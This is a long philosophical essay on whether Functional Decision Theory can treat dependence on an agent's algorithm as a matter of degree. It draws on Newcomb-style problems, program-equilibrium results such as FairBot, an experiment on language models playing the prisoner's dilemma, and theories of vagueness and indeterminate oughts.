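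If there are five million Scots, half a million of them are readers. Each reader you remove from the story lowers ΔP by one in five million and takes 20 cents off the advantage of one-boxing. One-boxing and two-boxing are equally good when 5,000 readers are left. Although each reader's choice either depends on yours or doesn't, the value doesn't jump, because the predictor in effect averages over a whole nation.

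MacAskill's S is a single process, so the defender can't average over many processes and needs S itself to depend partly on the agent's algorithm. Let *r* be the strength of this dependence, meaning the chance that a process would match the algorithm's output, whichever output the algorithm gave. *r* differs from *q*, the agent's credence that the box depends on her algorithm. If she knew every relevant fact, *q* would be 0 or 1, but *r* could still be 0.3. Partial dependence could therefore remove the jump for a fully informed agent, which uncertainty cannot do.

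### How closely a partner has to follow you

The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy shows how large *r* must be. For the exact twin in Heighn's example, who computes the same decision procedure as you, *r* is 1. For a stranger whose choice is independent of your algorithm, it is 0. Let *c* be the chance that your partner cooperates when she isn't following you. With Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

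Value of cooperating = 3r + 3c(1 − r)

Value of defecting = r + (1 + 4c)(1 − r)

The term 1 + 4c is what you expect from defecting against a partner who isn't following you: 5 if she cooperates and 1 if she doesn't. Subtracting gives:

**Advantage of cooperating = 2r − (1 + c)(1 − r)**

This is positive when *r* exceeds (1 + c)/(3 + c).

| Partner's chance of cooperating otherwise (c) | Cooperate if r exceeds |
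|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.385 |
| 0.5 | 0.429 |
| 0.75 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

The threshold rises with *c* because defecting gains you 2 points against a partner who would have cooperated anyway, but only 1 point against one who would have defected. So the share of the time a partner needs to follow you ranges from a third to a half, depending on what she does the rest of the time.

These figures depend on the sizes of the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game only by how each player ranks the outcomes. That ranking shows that defecting is better whatever the other player does, but it doesn't determine a threshold for *r*. In Lewis's version, where defecting is worth $1,000 and your partner's cooperation is worth $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001 for any value of *c*.

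If *r* falls gradually as the partner becomes less like you, the value no longer jumps anywhere in the series from copy to stranger. When *c* is one half, the advantage of cooperating is 3.5*r* − 1.5, which falls from 2 points for an exact copy to −1.5 for a stranger. If *r* falls in a thousand equal steps, each step lowers the advantage by 0.0035 points.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) build a similar quantity into game theory. They consider players who share a strategy and ask whether one would gain by changing it, given that each of the others makes the same change with probability *b*. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If both players are defecting, switching to cooperation gives an expected payoff of 2*b* instead of 1. If both are cooperating, switching to defection gives 3 − 2*b* instead of 2. Both comparisons favour cooperation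 when *b* is above one half. When *b* is 0, their solution is the standard one, in which each player assumes that the others won't change strategy. When *b* is 1, it is the best outcome that identical players can reach by acting alike.

Kundu and colleagues also prove that in a two-player game, players who settle on such a solution fall short of the best symmetric outcome by at most (1 − *b*) times the range of the payoffs. If the range is 3 points and *b* is 0.99, the shortfall is at most 0.03 points. However, for values of *b* strictly between 0 and 1, some games have no such solution.

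The defender still has to explain where *r* comes from. A near-copy with *c* at one half and *r* at 0.98 makes the same choice as you 99% of the time. A partner whose choices merely correlate with yours might match you just as often, but FDT sets *r* to 0 for her. The defender therefore needs more than the observed rate of agreement to tell the two partners apart.

### What could fix the strength

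Bentham's Bulldog argues that there is no suitable measure of how much your algorithm affects another one. The measure can't depend on irrelevant features, such as whether the two agents make similar jokes. It also can't be the correlation between their final decisions, because FDT is supposed to ignore mere correlation. He sees no other candidate, so he concludes that any measure is either arbitrary or tracks statistical correlation, which would turn FDT into a form of EDT.

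If the defender accepts correlation as the measure of dependence, then according to Bentham's Bulldog she holds "updateless EDT". This theory evaluates a disposition by how well off you would expect to be on learning that your algorithm has it, judged from the outset and not from your present situation. It differs from ordinary EDT in XOR Blackmail, where ordinary EDT recommends paying because paying is good news once the letter has come. Updateless EDT recommends refusing because, judged from the outset, a disposition to pay doesn't make termites any less likely and costs $1,000 whenever the house is sound. But updateless EDT also recommends one-boxing when a gene correlates with the disposition to one-box, and it recommends not smoking in the lesion case for the same reason. The defender has therefore removed the jump by giving up the verdict that separated FDT from EDT.

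The defender could also measure dependence by comparing how two processes respond across many versions of a problem. If the transparent box held $2,000,000 instead of $1,000, you would take both boxes, and so would a near-copy. A gene would leave the same trace in your blood whatever the transparent box held. This measure gives the near-copy a high score and the gene a low one, even if both match your choice 99% of the time in the standard problem. The measure is still statistical, but it doesn't commit the defender to EDT's advice about lesions, so Bentham's Bulldog's claim that a statistical measure must do so is too strong.

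The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because someone has to decide which problems to compare. If the measure covers only the dilemma you face, it reduces to the correlation between your decision and your partner's in that dilemma. If it covers every possible situation, a partner who orders different sandwiches counts as less similar to you. The measure has to give most weight to the relevant problems, and FDT has no rule for identifying them.

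Kundu and colleagues encountered a practical version of this. They scored the similarity of five language models by how often their answers agreed on existing question sets, then told the models their scores and had them play the prisoner's dilemma. When the questions were about moral choices or personality, the scores were high and the models mostly cooperated, averaging about 1.7 points each, where full cooperation earns 2. Changing only the questions used for scoring, to a set of very hard academic ones, lowered the scores so much that the same models nearly always defected and averaged 1.02 points.

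A natural response is to prefer the questions whose answers best predict how the partner will behave in the dilemma. Kundu and colleagues take a similar view in discussing Gemini and Claude models, which treated scores as a reason to cooperate even when the scores were supposedly based on coin tosses. They think a score can justify cooperating only if it is evidence about the other player's strategic behaviour. But a defender who chooses the measure by how well it predicts the partner's behaviour is relying on correlation again. Kundu and colleagues accept this for their own model, which they think requires some EDT-style reasoning, because a causal theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation would defect whatever the score.

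The defender can answer that she wants evidence about what the partner would do if your algorithm gave a different output, not just about what the partner will do. That keeps the measure distinct from EDT's, but it assumes the relation that the measure was meant to explain. Even a good score would still have to be converted into *r*. Two agents who agree on 90% of questions don't necessarily have a 90% chance of moving together on the question they face, because it may be one of the 10% on which they disagree.

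How much the arbitrariness matters depends on the stakes. With Hofstadter's payoffs, two reasonable measures that put *r* at 0.8 and 0.9 lead to the same recommendation, so a defender can accept the disagreement. But in the smoking lesion problem, a graded theory recommends smoking only if *r* is below 0.001, and a defender must justify that near-zero figure against every measure that registers even slight similarity between a cluster of cells and the brain it influences.

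### Whichever algorithm you run

Kocurek reads "my algorithm" as whichever algorithm I turn out to run, which provides a different source of intermediate values. An agent who is unsure how she makes decisions can assign probabilities to several algorithms she might be running and ask what the predictor would have done in each case.

Graded dependence suits the part of MacAskill's argument in which S gradually turns into a predictor. Suppose a cluster of cells responds to a few features of your brain. If you had been running a two-boxing algorithm, only some of those features might have been different, so the cluster might or might not have left the box empty. ΔP can then be 0.2 for a crude cluster and 0.9 for a sophisticated one, and nobody has to decide when the cluster starts to implement your algorithm. ΔP is 0 for the original gene, because running a different algorithm wouldn't have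 changed the gene you were born with.

Kocurek discusses predictors rather than twins, and his reading seems to fit twins less well. If someone built your twin from a scan of your brain, then a different algorithm in you would have meant a different algorithm in the twin. But if a factory made both of you from one template, and you imagine only yourself running a different algorithm, the twin stays as it was, *r* is 0, and you should defect. To get cooperation, you must also imagine a different template, and ordinary counterfactuals don't usually change the past in that way. This reading makes dependence vary smoothly by tying it to causal history, but Yudkowsky and Soares wanted dependence to hold even between calculators with no shared history.

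The objection also doesn't apply to every agent. Kocurek exempts agents who meet a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness, which requires an agent to be certain that she would still be running the function she actually runs even if her algorithm gave a different output. He thinks people rarely meet this condition, though someone might after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. So might a theorist so devoted to one decision theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might also meet it, and FDT's designers had such agents in mind.

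For those agents, *r* is a probability under an impossible supposition, and Schwarz had doubted that such probabilities could obey the laws of probability. If you suppose that a statement and its negation are both true, each seems to get probability 1, although the two should add up to 1. Kocurek answers by separating the language the agent reasons in from the language a theorist uses to describe her. On this account, an agent assesses an impossible supposition by considering other ways of interpreting its terms and seeing what would follow. If the supposition is strange enough, her "not" may no longer mean what the theorist's "not" means, so the laws can hold without exception in the theorist's language.

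This shows that *r* can be a genuine probability but leaves its value open. Kocurek says that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which. He also doubts that any single ordering of possibilities works in every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which orderings give them the most utility. The choice would then no longer be arbitrary, but how much utility an ordering gives depends on the predictors and partners the agent meets while learning.

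### Credence in mathematical facts

Logical induction, a method developed at MIRI, assigns degrees of belief to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory requires certainty about everything that follows from what you know, so it doesn't let you assign a one in ten chance to a distant digit of pi being 7. A logical inductor can assign that probability and revise it as it calculates.

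An agent can apply this to her own algorithm before she has finished deliberating. Suppose she gives a 45% chance to her algorithm and her partner's both outputting "cooperate", 45% to both outputting "defect", and 5% to each of the two ways they could differ. Her partner's algorithm then outputs "cooperate" with probability 0.9 given that hers does, and with probability 0.1 given that hers outputs "defect", so ΔP is 0.8. She can calculate this from her uncertainty about which mathematical statement is true, without imagining that a false one is true.

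But the method doesn't distinguish dependence from correlation. If the same agent believes that her algorithm's output and a gene go together 99% of the time, she gets a ΔP of 0.98 for the gene as well. Demski, who regards logical induction as significant progress, conceded in 2019 that it had so far produced only a kind of evidential conditional, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general. The remedy proposed in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* has the same limitation.

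### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists and game theorists have studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the link between the two decisions is exact enough to prove. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it chooses. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

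J. V. Howard (1988) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does when it runs. Both programs then defect, and with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player's score falls from 2 to 1. A version of FDT that counted only identical algorithms would be just as fragile.

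*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, 2014) replaces the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice seems to require the other's to be settled first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. The system can prove this conditional from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and both FairBots cooperate.

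This argument doesn't depend on the programs' comments or the language they're written in. The two programs needn't look for proofs in the same formal system either. Barasz and colleagues' programs have unlimited time to search, but Critch proves that programs with a limit on proof length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. He reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists guessed wrongly or gave invalid arguments when he asked them what two such programs would do.

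Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) uses simulation instead of proof. His program cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations would go on forever without that 1%, but it eventually ends in cooperation, which every level above copies. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the simulating and proof-based programs can also cooperate with each other, although they have almost no code or method in common.

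Oesterheld's program depends on you only partially. It copies your choice with probability 0.99 and cooperates otherwise, so *r* is 0.99 and *c* is 1. As the chance of unconditional cooperation rises, *r* falls smoothly. At 50% it reaches one half, the threshold for Hofstadter's payoffs, below which defecting is the better reply. The programmer wrote *r* into the code, so it is not an observed correlation or a similarity score that someone assigned. But it has a definite value only because the program chooses at random between copying you and cooperating regardless. A near-copy that reasons slightly differently from you makes no such random choice.

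Proof-based programs count against Bentham's Bulldog's view that FDT has no basis for a verdict unless two algorithms match perfectly. Critch imagines two FairBots with different limits, running on separate computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time. Neither answer has a causal effect on the other, but anyone can verify from the code that one FairBot can't defect while the other cooperates. The two algorithms are different, and the link between them rests on proof rather than on how often they have agreed.

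FairBot is not an FDT agent. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though that program would cooperate whatever FairBot did. In that case *r* is 0, and FDT would defect. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second condition roughly tests whether the opponent's choice responds to anything, and PrudentBot defects against the program that always cooperates, as FDT would.

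These results also don't give a causal theorist a reason to change her mind. She can submit FairBot too, because submitting it causes the other program to find a proof and cooperate. Critch considers the two rooms a challenge to CDT, since a purely causal analysis suggests that a FairBot would do better to print "defect". A causal theorist can reply that she made her choice when she submitted the program, and that she chose well. Results about which programs to submit therefore support FDT only for someone who already thinks that the running program is what should be evaluated.

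Proofs don't make dependence gradual, either. FairBot cooperates with its twin only if its limit on proof length is high enough, so at some point raising the limit by one character changes both players' choices. As with the climber's rope, the extra character matters because it changes what actually happens. These proofs are also available only to programs that can read each other's code, and near-copies in separate cells can't.

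*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) loosens this requirement. Each player submits a policy that chooses an action based only on a single number measuring how different the two policies are. Submitting a less cooperative policy changes this number, and the other policy can punish the player in response, so cooperation can be stable without anyone reading code. The influence is again causal. The paper leaves open how agents would observe their similarity in realistic settings, but conjectures that knowing that similar learning procedures produced their policies might be enough.

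### An agent who can outcompute her predictor

A defender might say that a prediction depends on your algorithm if you can prove that the prediction matches its output. But any two statements you can prove are also provably equivalent, even if they are unrelated. Once you have proved that you will one-box and that you carry a certain gene, you can prove that you one-box if and only if you carry it. So you must be able to prove the match before you have worked out your own choice. Demski points to modal UDT, a toy theory that uses provability in roughly this way. Its agent can compare several possible outputs, although only one is the actual output, because there are limits on what it can prove.

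Dependence then varies with the agent's computing power, and the problem Agent Simulates Predictor relies on this. User cousin_it posted it as an example problem around 2010, and LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists several later attempts to solve it. The agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who has far less computing power than she does. The predictor can't simulate her but can reason about her in general terms. She runs the predictor's entire program before choosing, so she knows the prediction, treats it as a fixed fact, and takes both boxes. The predictor foresaw that she would reason like this and left the opaque box empty, so she gets $1,000. A slower agent who couldn't finish the simulation would have taken only the opaque box and received $1,000,000.

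No measure of similarity between algorithms could handle this case on its own. Similarity is symmetric, but here each party works out what the other will do by a different method, and the result depends on who has more time. If you increased the agent's time one second at a time, some single extra second would let the simulation finish, and she would switch from one-boxing to two-boxing. With an infallible predictor, her estimate of the advantage of one-boxing would drop from $999,000 to −$1,000.

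This version of MacAskill's series is unfair because an agent who has finished the simulation also has new evidence. She knows what is in the box, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and an EDT agent would switch as well. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it recommends one-boxing in the transparent version, so it should also recommend disregarding what the simulation revealed. Formal versions of the theory fail here because they treat whatever the agent has calculated as settled, and Demski cites this failure as one reason to think that FDT-like theories two-box too often.

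Some of the discussion on LessWrong is about whether the problem is fair to the agent, since her payoff depends on how she reaches her choice as well as on what she chooses. A predictor with limited power can follow a short argument for one-boxing but not a long simulation that ends in one-boxing. The agent could get around this by settling on a policy early, while she can still see from a short argument that one-boxers get the million, and keeping to it whatever she calculates later. She would need a rule for how long to think before settling, because she may miss real links between her choice and the prediction if she stops too soon, but will lose the link by computing the prediction if she waits too long.

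## Whether there is a sharp line to find

MacAskill says that no sharp line separates predictions from mere statistical regularities, but that FDT's recommendation must change sharply somewhere between them. Both claims can be true because the first is about the world and the second is about the theory. Processes become more like predictors by degrees, but FDT, at least as MacAskill reads it, requires a yes or no answer about whether the contents of the box depend on your algorithm. So either the answer changes at a precise cell in S that looks no more important than its neighbours, or there is no such cell and FDT makes no recommendation for the intermediate versions of S.

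### The two calculators

MacAskill argues that FDT often has no verdict, using an example with two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign land, is identical except that it shows a minus sign where you would expect none and omits it where you would expect one. If you enter 6,288 + 1,048, the ordinary calculator displays 7,336 and the foreign one −7,336.

If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then gives its negative, so the calculators run different algorithms. But if people there write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill claims there is no deeper fact about which description is right, because the calculators are just two physical processes, and which algorithm each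 one runs depends on how somebody interprets its inputs and outputs.

He thinks this affects Newcomb's problem even when the predictor simulates you. Whether the simulation runs your algorithm depends on how its symbols are interpreted, so you should one-box under one interpretation and two-box under another. He expects the same trouble for any account of when algorithms are similar, or of when one depends on another.

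MacAskill's calculator example goes further than his objection about small changes. In that objection, the simulator at the end of the series is a clear case of dependence, and the puzzle is about the cases in between. If the calculators show what he thinks they do, there are no clear cases.

### When two processes run the same algorithm

Heighn thinks that the calculators run different algorithms but that this doesn't matter. Both use a sub-algorithm that works out the correct sum, and the foreign calculator then adds or removes a minus sign. Both therefore depend on the same function, which is all FDT requires. In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn adds that how people interpret the sign is not a property of either calculator.

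Someone could object that Heighn has also chosen an interpretation, by treating the ordinary sum as basic and the change of sign as an extra step. You could equally say that both calculators work out the negative of the sum and that ours then reverses the sign. But on either description, the two displays would change together if the sum were different. If the sum had been 7,337, one calculator would have shown 7,337 and the other −7,337.

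The same is true of a simulation that prints "two-box" whenever it predicts that you will one-box. As long as the predictor fills the box when she sees "two-box", supposing that your algorithm outputs "one-box" means supposing that the box is full. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar point about a simulation that answers in French. You and the simulation also differ in weight, power use and speed, but those differences don't affect what is in the box, so an interpretation that ignores them isn't arbitrary.

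Pragmatic FDT, the variant that searches for mirrors of the agent's decision process, turns this idea into a definition. Suppose that one process computes a function *f* and another computes *g*. They are equivalent if there is a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that, for every input *x* that it covers:

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

In the calculator example, φ keeps the inputs the same and reverses the sign of every output. The relabelling can treat physically different events as the same, so every way of typing 2 + 2 counts as one input. It also doesn't have to cover everything the processes do. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself, for example, you only need to know that you will both cooperate or both defect.

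MacAskill thinks that accounts of this kind usually count too many physical processes as running a given algorithm. They rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and because there are many possible mappings, many physical processes run many algorithms at once. If a process in the US economy happened to be equivalent to your algorithm, then supposing that your algorithm had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different, which is clearly irrelevant to your choice of boxes. Abram Demski agrees that a successful account of dependence must avoid this consequence, and regards it as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

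Pragmatic FDT tries to avoid this problem by counting only equivalences that the agent can exploit. She has to understand how changing her output would affect the world through the other process, and stand to gain from the change. Nobody has proposed a plausible link of this kind between a person's brain and the economy.

Relabelling by itself still doesn't distinguish a gene from a simulation. If we relabel "one-box" as "has the gene" and "two-box" as "lacks the gene", the gene matches the agent's choice in the problem she actually faces as reliably as a simulation would. Comparing responses to other versions of the problem would exclude the gene, but a cluster of cells halfway along MacAskill's series will match the agent in some versions and not in others, and she would have to decide how many mismatches to allow. So the replies to the calculator example can preserve the clear cases at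 the two ends of the series, but they don't settle the cases between them.

Demski suggests that there may be no objective fact about whether a version of S depends on an agent's algorithm. Bayesians already accept that the probabilities used to represent a decision problem are partly subjective, and logical counterfactuals could be subjective in the same way. Two agents could then disagree about the dependence without either being mistaken. Demski concedes that the added indeterminacy is still a drawback. The comparison with probabilities is also imperfect, because shared evidence can bring two people's probabilities closer together, but nobody observes what would have followed from an output their algorithm didn't give.

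Demski also thinks decision theory isn't the only reason we need facts about which computations are running. Suppose that whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes. Then if there is no fact about what its brain computes, there is no fact about whether it is suffering. Anyone who holds this view of suffering has a reason to reject MacAskill's claim about the calculators. But they can still think that some simple organisms are borderline cases, so their view doesn't give FDT a precise boundary.

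### Heaps and oughts

The middle of MacAskill's series resembles the sorites paradox. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if it never does, you can keep removing grains until a single grain counts as a heap. The usual response is to reject the claim that one grain never makes the difference, called the tolerance premise. MacAskill's argument depends on a similar premise about cells and rational acts.

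Tolerance fails for moral permissibility too. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes series of acts that begin with a clearly permissible one and end with a clearly impermissible one, although no two neighbours seem different enough for only one of them to be wrong. His examples include how many lies an honest person may tell and how much blood you may take from someone. You may take a little of a donor's blood but not all of it, even though one more drop never seems to matter. If a strict tolerance premise were enough to refute FDT, it would also refute every moral theory that permits blood donation but forbids taking all of a donor's blood.

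This helps FDT only up to a point. The harm to the donor grows gradually, so taking one drop too many is only slightly worse than stopping at the limit. But if dependence is all or nothing, one cell too many in S changes the relative value of one-boxing by $980,000.

### Choosing in the middle of the series

Suppose an agent knows everything about how S works and knows that S is a borderline case of depending on her algorithm. What she should do depends partly on what it means to be a borderline case.

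According to epistemicism, a view developed by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, a precise number of grains makes a heap, but nobody can know that number. Dependence would likewise begin at a precise but unknowable cell. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that S is past that cell and averages over the two possibilities, one-boxing is better by $293,000.

Williams questions whether she should average. He thinks that what you ought to do given your information depends on your uncertainty about facts, but not on your uncertainty about what is valuable. If her uncertainty is factual, one-boxing is better by $293,000. If it is about what is valuable, one-boxing is either $979,000 better or $1,000 worse, and she can't know which. He leans towards calling such uncertainty factual, but knows of no compelling argument either way.

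An unknowable boundary is also harder to accept for oughts than for heaps. Williamson explains our ignorance by the boundary's dependence on how a whole community uses a word. Slightly different usage would have moved it, so even a correct guess could easily have been wrong. That may be true of "heap", but if another society applied "permissible" to different acts, we would think we disagreed with them about what is permissible, not that their word meant something else. Williams concludes that the explanation doesn't work for such words. It would be equally odd if $980,000 depended on how strangers use the phrase "same algorithm". Williams also notes a related objection, that a reason for you to act must be something you could come to know if you reasoned well enough. The position of an unknowable cell could not be such a reason.

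Supervaluationists reject the hidden boundary. They think there are many acceptable ways to draw the line, and that a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Dependence begins at some cell however the line is drawn, so it is definitely true that there is such a cell. MacAskill would then be right that FDT's recommendation switches somewhere. But since the cell differs from line to line, no particular cell would definitely be the one where it switches.

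This leaves the agent in the middle without a definite recommendation. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, considers two rules for such cases. Under Caprice, she may do anything that is best under at least one way of drawing the line. Under Randomize, she picks an act at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of lines under which it is best. If S counts as dependent under 30% of the lines, she has a 30% chance of one-boxing.

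Randomize doesn't take into account how much is at stake. If S counts as dependent on only 1% of the lines, an agent who follows Randomize almost always two-boxes, whereas an agent who averaged with the same weights would one-box and expect to gain $8,800 by it. Also, a predictor who can't foresee how a fifty-fifty choice will come out will be right only half the time, so her accuracy won't stay at 99% throughout the series.

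Williams argues that arbitrary choices should constrain later ones. Suppose the agent one-boxes against one version of S and then two-boxes against the next, which has one more cell. If both versions depend on her algorithm, two-boxing was a mistake that cost $979,000. If neither does, one-boxing was a mistake that cost $1,000. If only the more complicated version does, she was wrong both times. At least one of her choices is wrong wherever the line is drawn, so once she has one-boxed against the simpler version, she should one-box against the more complicated one.

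Williams applies the same idea to people classifying a series of colours that runs from red to orange. His model has 99 borderline patches and 100 equally acceptable places for the boundary. If we replace the patches with versions of S, an agent who starts near the gene has a 99% chance of two-boxing against the first version. If she two-boxes against the first 90, only ten places for the boundary remain, and nine of them put the 91st version on the two-boxing side, so she has a 90% chance of two-boxing again. If she had met the 91st version first, the chance would have been 9%.

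The model may also explain why MacAskill's premise is appealing. If you ask her about any one step, without first asking about the others, there is a 99% chance that she will deny that dependence begins there, although she will never deny that it begins somewhere.

Elga, another philosopher, noticed an awkward consequence of Williams's theory. Suppose that half of all people carry the gene, and that someone offers the agent an extra dollar to decide in five minutes instead of now. She knows that if she waits, she will be equally likely to choose either act. If the box depends on her algorithm, one-boxing now is worth $990,000. If it doesn't, two-boxing now is worth $501,000. Waiting is worth $500,501 in both cases, so it is never the best option, wherever the line is drawn, even though it would leave her with the same options and an extra dollar. Williams agrees that she should wait. She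 could solve the problem by deciding now what she will do in five minutes, but he points out that this doesn't help in more complicated cases, where she would have to plan for every contingency.

Other philosophers have also challenged Williams's theory. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* proposes alternatives to it and defends the view that no requirement of rationality is essentially about how your attitudes or choices fit together over time. Bales (2017) gives a counterexample to two existing accounts of whether you should choose an option when it is indeterminate whether the option is permissible.

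The remaining treatment holds that truth comes in degrees. On this view, it might be 0.3 true that the box depends on the agent's algorithm. This degree of truth is different from the strength of dependence *r*, which is a chance. For example, it could be completely true that a process has a 30% chance of matching whatever the agent outputs.

Williams uses a bowerbird that loves blue things to show how degrees of truth could affect value. If objects count in proportion to how blue they are, two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 are worth 1.2, more than one fully blue object. FDT could treat dependence in the same way. If the dependence held to degree 0.3, one-boxing would be better by $293,000, and if the degree rose gradually along the series, the value would not jump.

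For cases where it is indeterminate which act is right, however, Williams suggests that people who believe in degrees of truth should choose the act that is permissible to the highest degree. At 0.3 she would two-box, because it is 0.7 true that two-boxing is right. He acknowledges that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, to do whatever is most likely to be right, is mistaken. A doctor shouldn't prescribe a drug that will probably cure a patient but might kill her, if a safe drug works nearly as well. Williams's rule seems equally unattractive here, since following it means giving up $293,000 to avoid a possible loss of $1,000.

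| Treatment | What 30% measures | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown sharp boundary, with averaging | Her credence that S depends on her algorithm | One-boxes |
| Many acceptable lines, with Caprice | The share of lines on which S depends on it | Either act |
| Many acceptable lines, with Randomize | The share of lines on which S depends on it | One-boxes with a 30% chance |
| Degrees of truth, with weighted values | How true it is that S depends on it | One-boxes |
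| Degrees of truth, choosing the act most truly permissible | How true it is that S depends on it | Two-boxes |

FDT therefore needs more than an account of dependence to determine what she should do in the middle of the series. A defender could try to avoid this by counting only processes that definitely depend on the algorithm, so that she two-boxes in every borderline case, but the value of one-boxing would then jump where definite dependence begins. That boundary may also have borderline cases, as Williams observes about rules of this kind.

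### Whether tolerance is reasonable for oughts

The blood example shows that strict tolerance doesn't hold for what one ought to do. But the critic can still rely on the weaker premise that a tiny change in S can't greatly alter how much better one act is than the other. Unlike strict tolerance, this premise doesn't lead to a sorites paradox, because many small changes in value can add up to a large one.

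The weaker premise also seems more reasonable for claims about what you ought to do than any similar premise about words like "heap". If people agreed that a heap needs at least 50 grains, the rule would be arbitrary but harmless. But if one more cell makes one-boxing $980,000 better, you would expect someone to be able to explain why that cell gives you so much more reason to one-box.

Survival may be a counterexample. Williams borrows a machine called the Cabinet from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Alpha goes in, Omega comes out, and dials determine how drastically the machine alters the person inside. On mild settings Alpha survives as Omega, on extreme settings he doesn't, and in between it is indeterminate whether he survives. Before he enters, Alpha, who cares only about himself, can give up a party to make an investment that will enrich Omega. Williams sets the payoffs so that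 investing is 90 units better than not investing if Alpha is Omega, and 10 units worse if he isn't.

If survival is all or nothing, and survival is what Alpha should care about, then at some point a tiny turn of a dial changes the relative value of investing by 100 units. FDT implies the same kind of jump in value. A defender of FDT can therefore say that her view is no worse off than the view that survival matters and is all or nothing.

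A critic could answer, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did about survival, that identity isn't what matters. Parfit thought we should care about psychological connections between people at different times, which come in degrees. FDT could similarly be revised so that what matters is how closely the box's contents follow your reasoning, instead of whether they follow it closely enough to count as dependent on it. The defender can reject this change, as many people reject Parfit's view. But her reasons for caring about dependence come mostly from cases of exact copies and full simulations. Someone who shares her intuitions about those cases can still doubt that a borderline link is ever worth $980,000 more than one with a single cell fewer.
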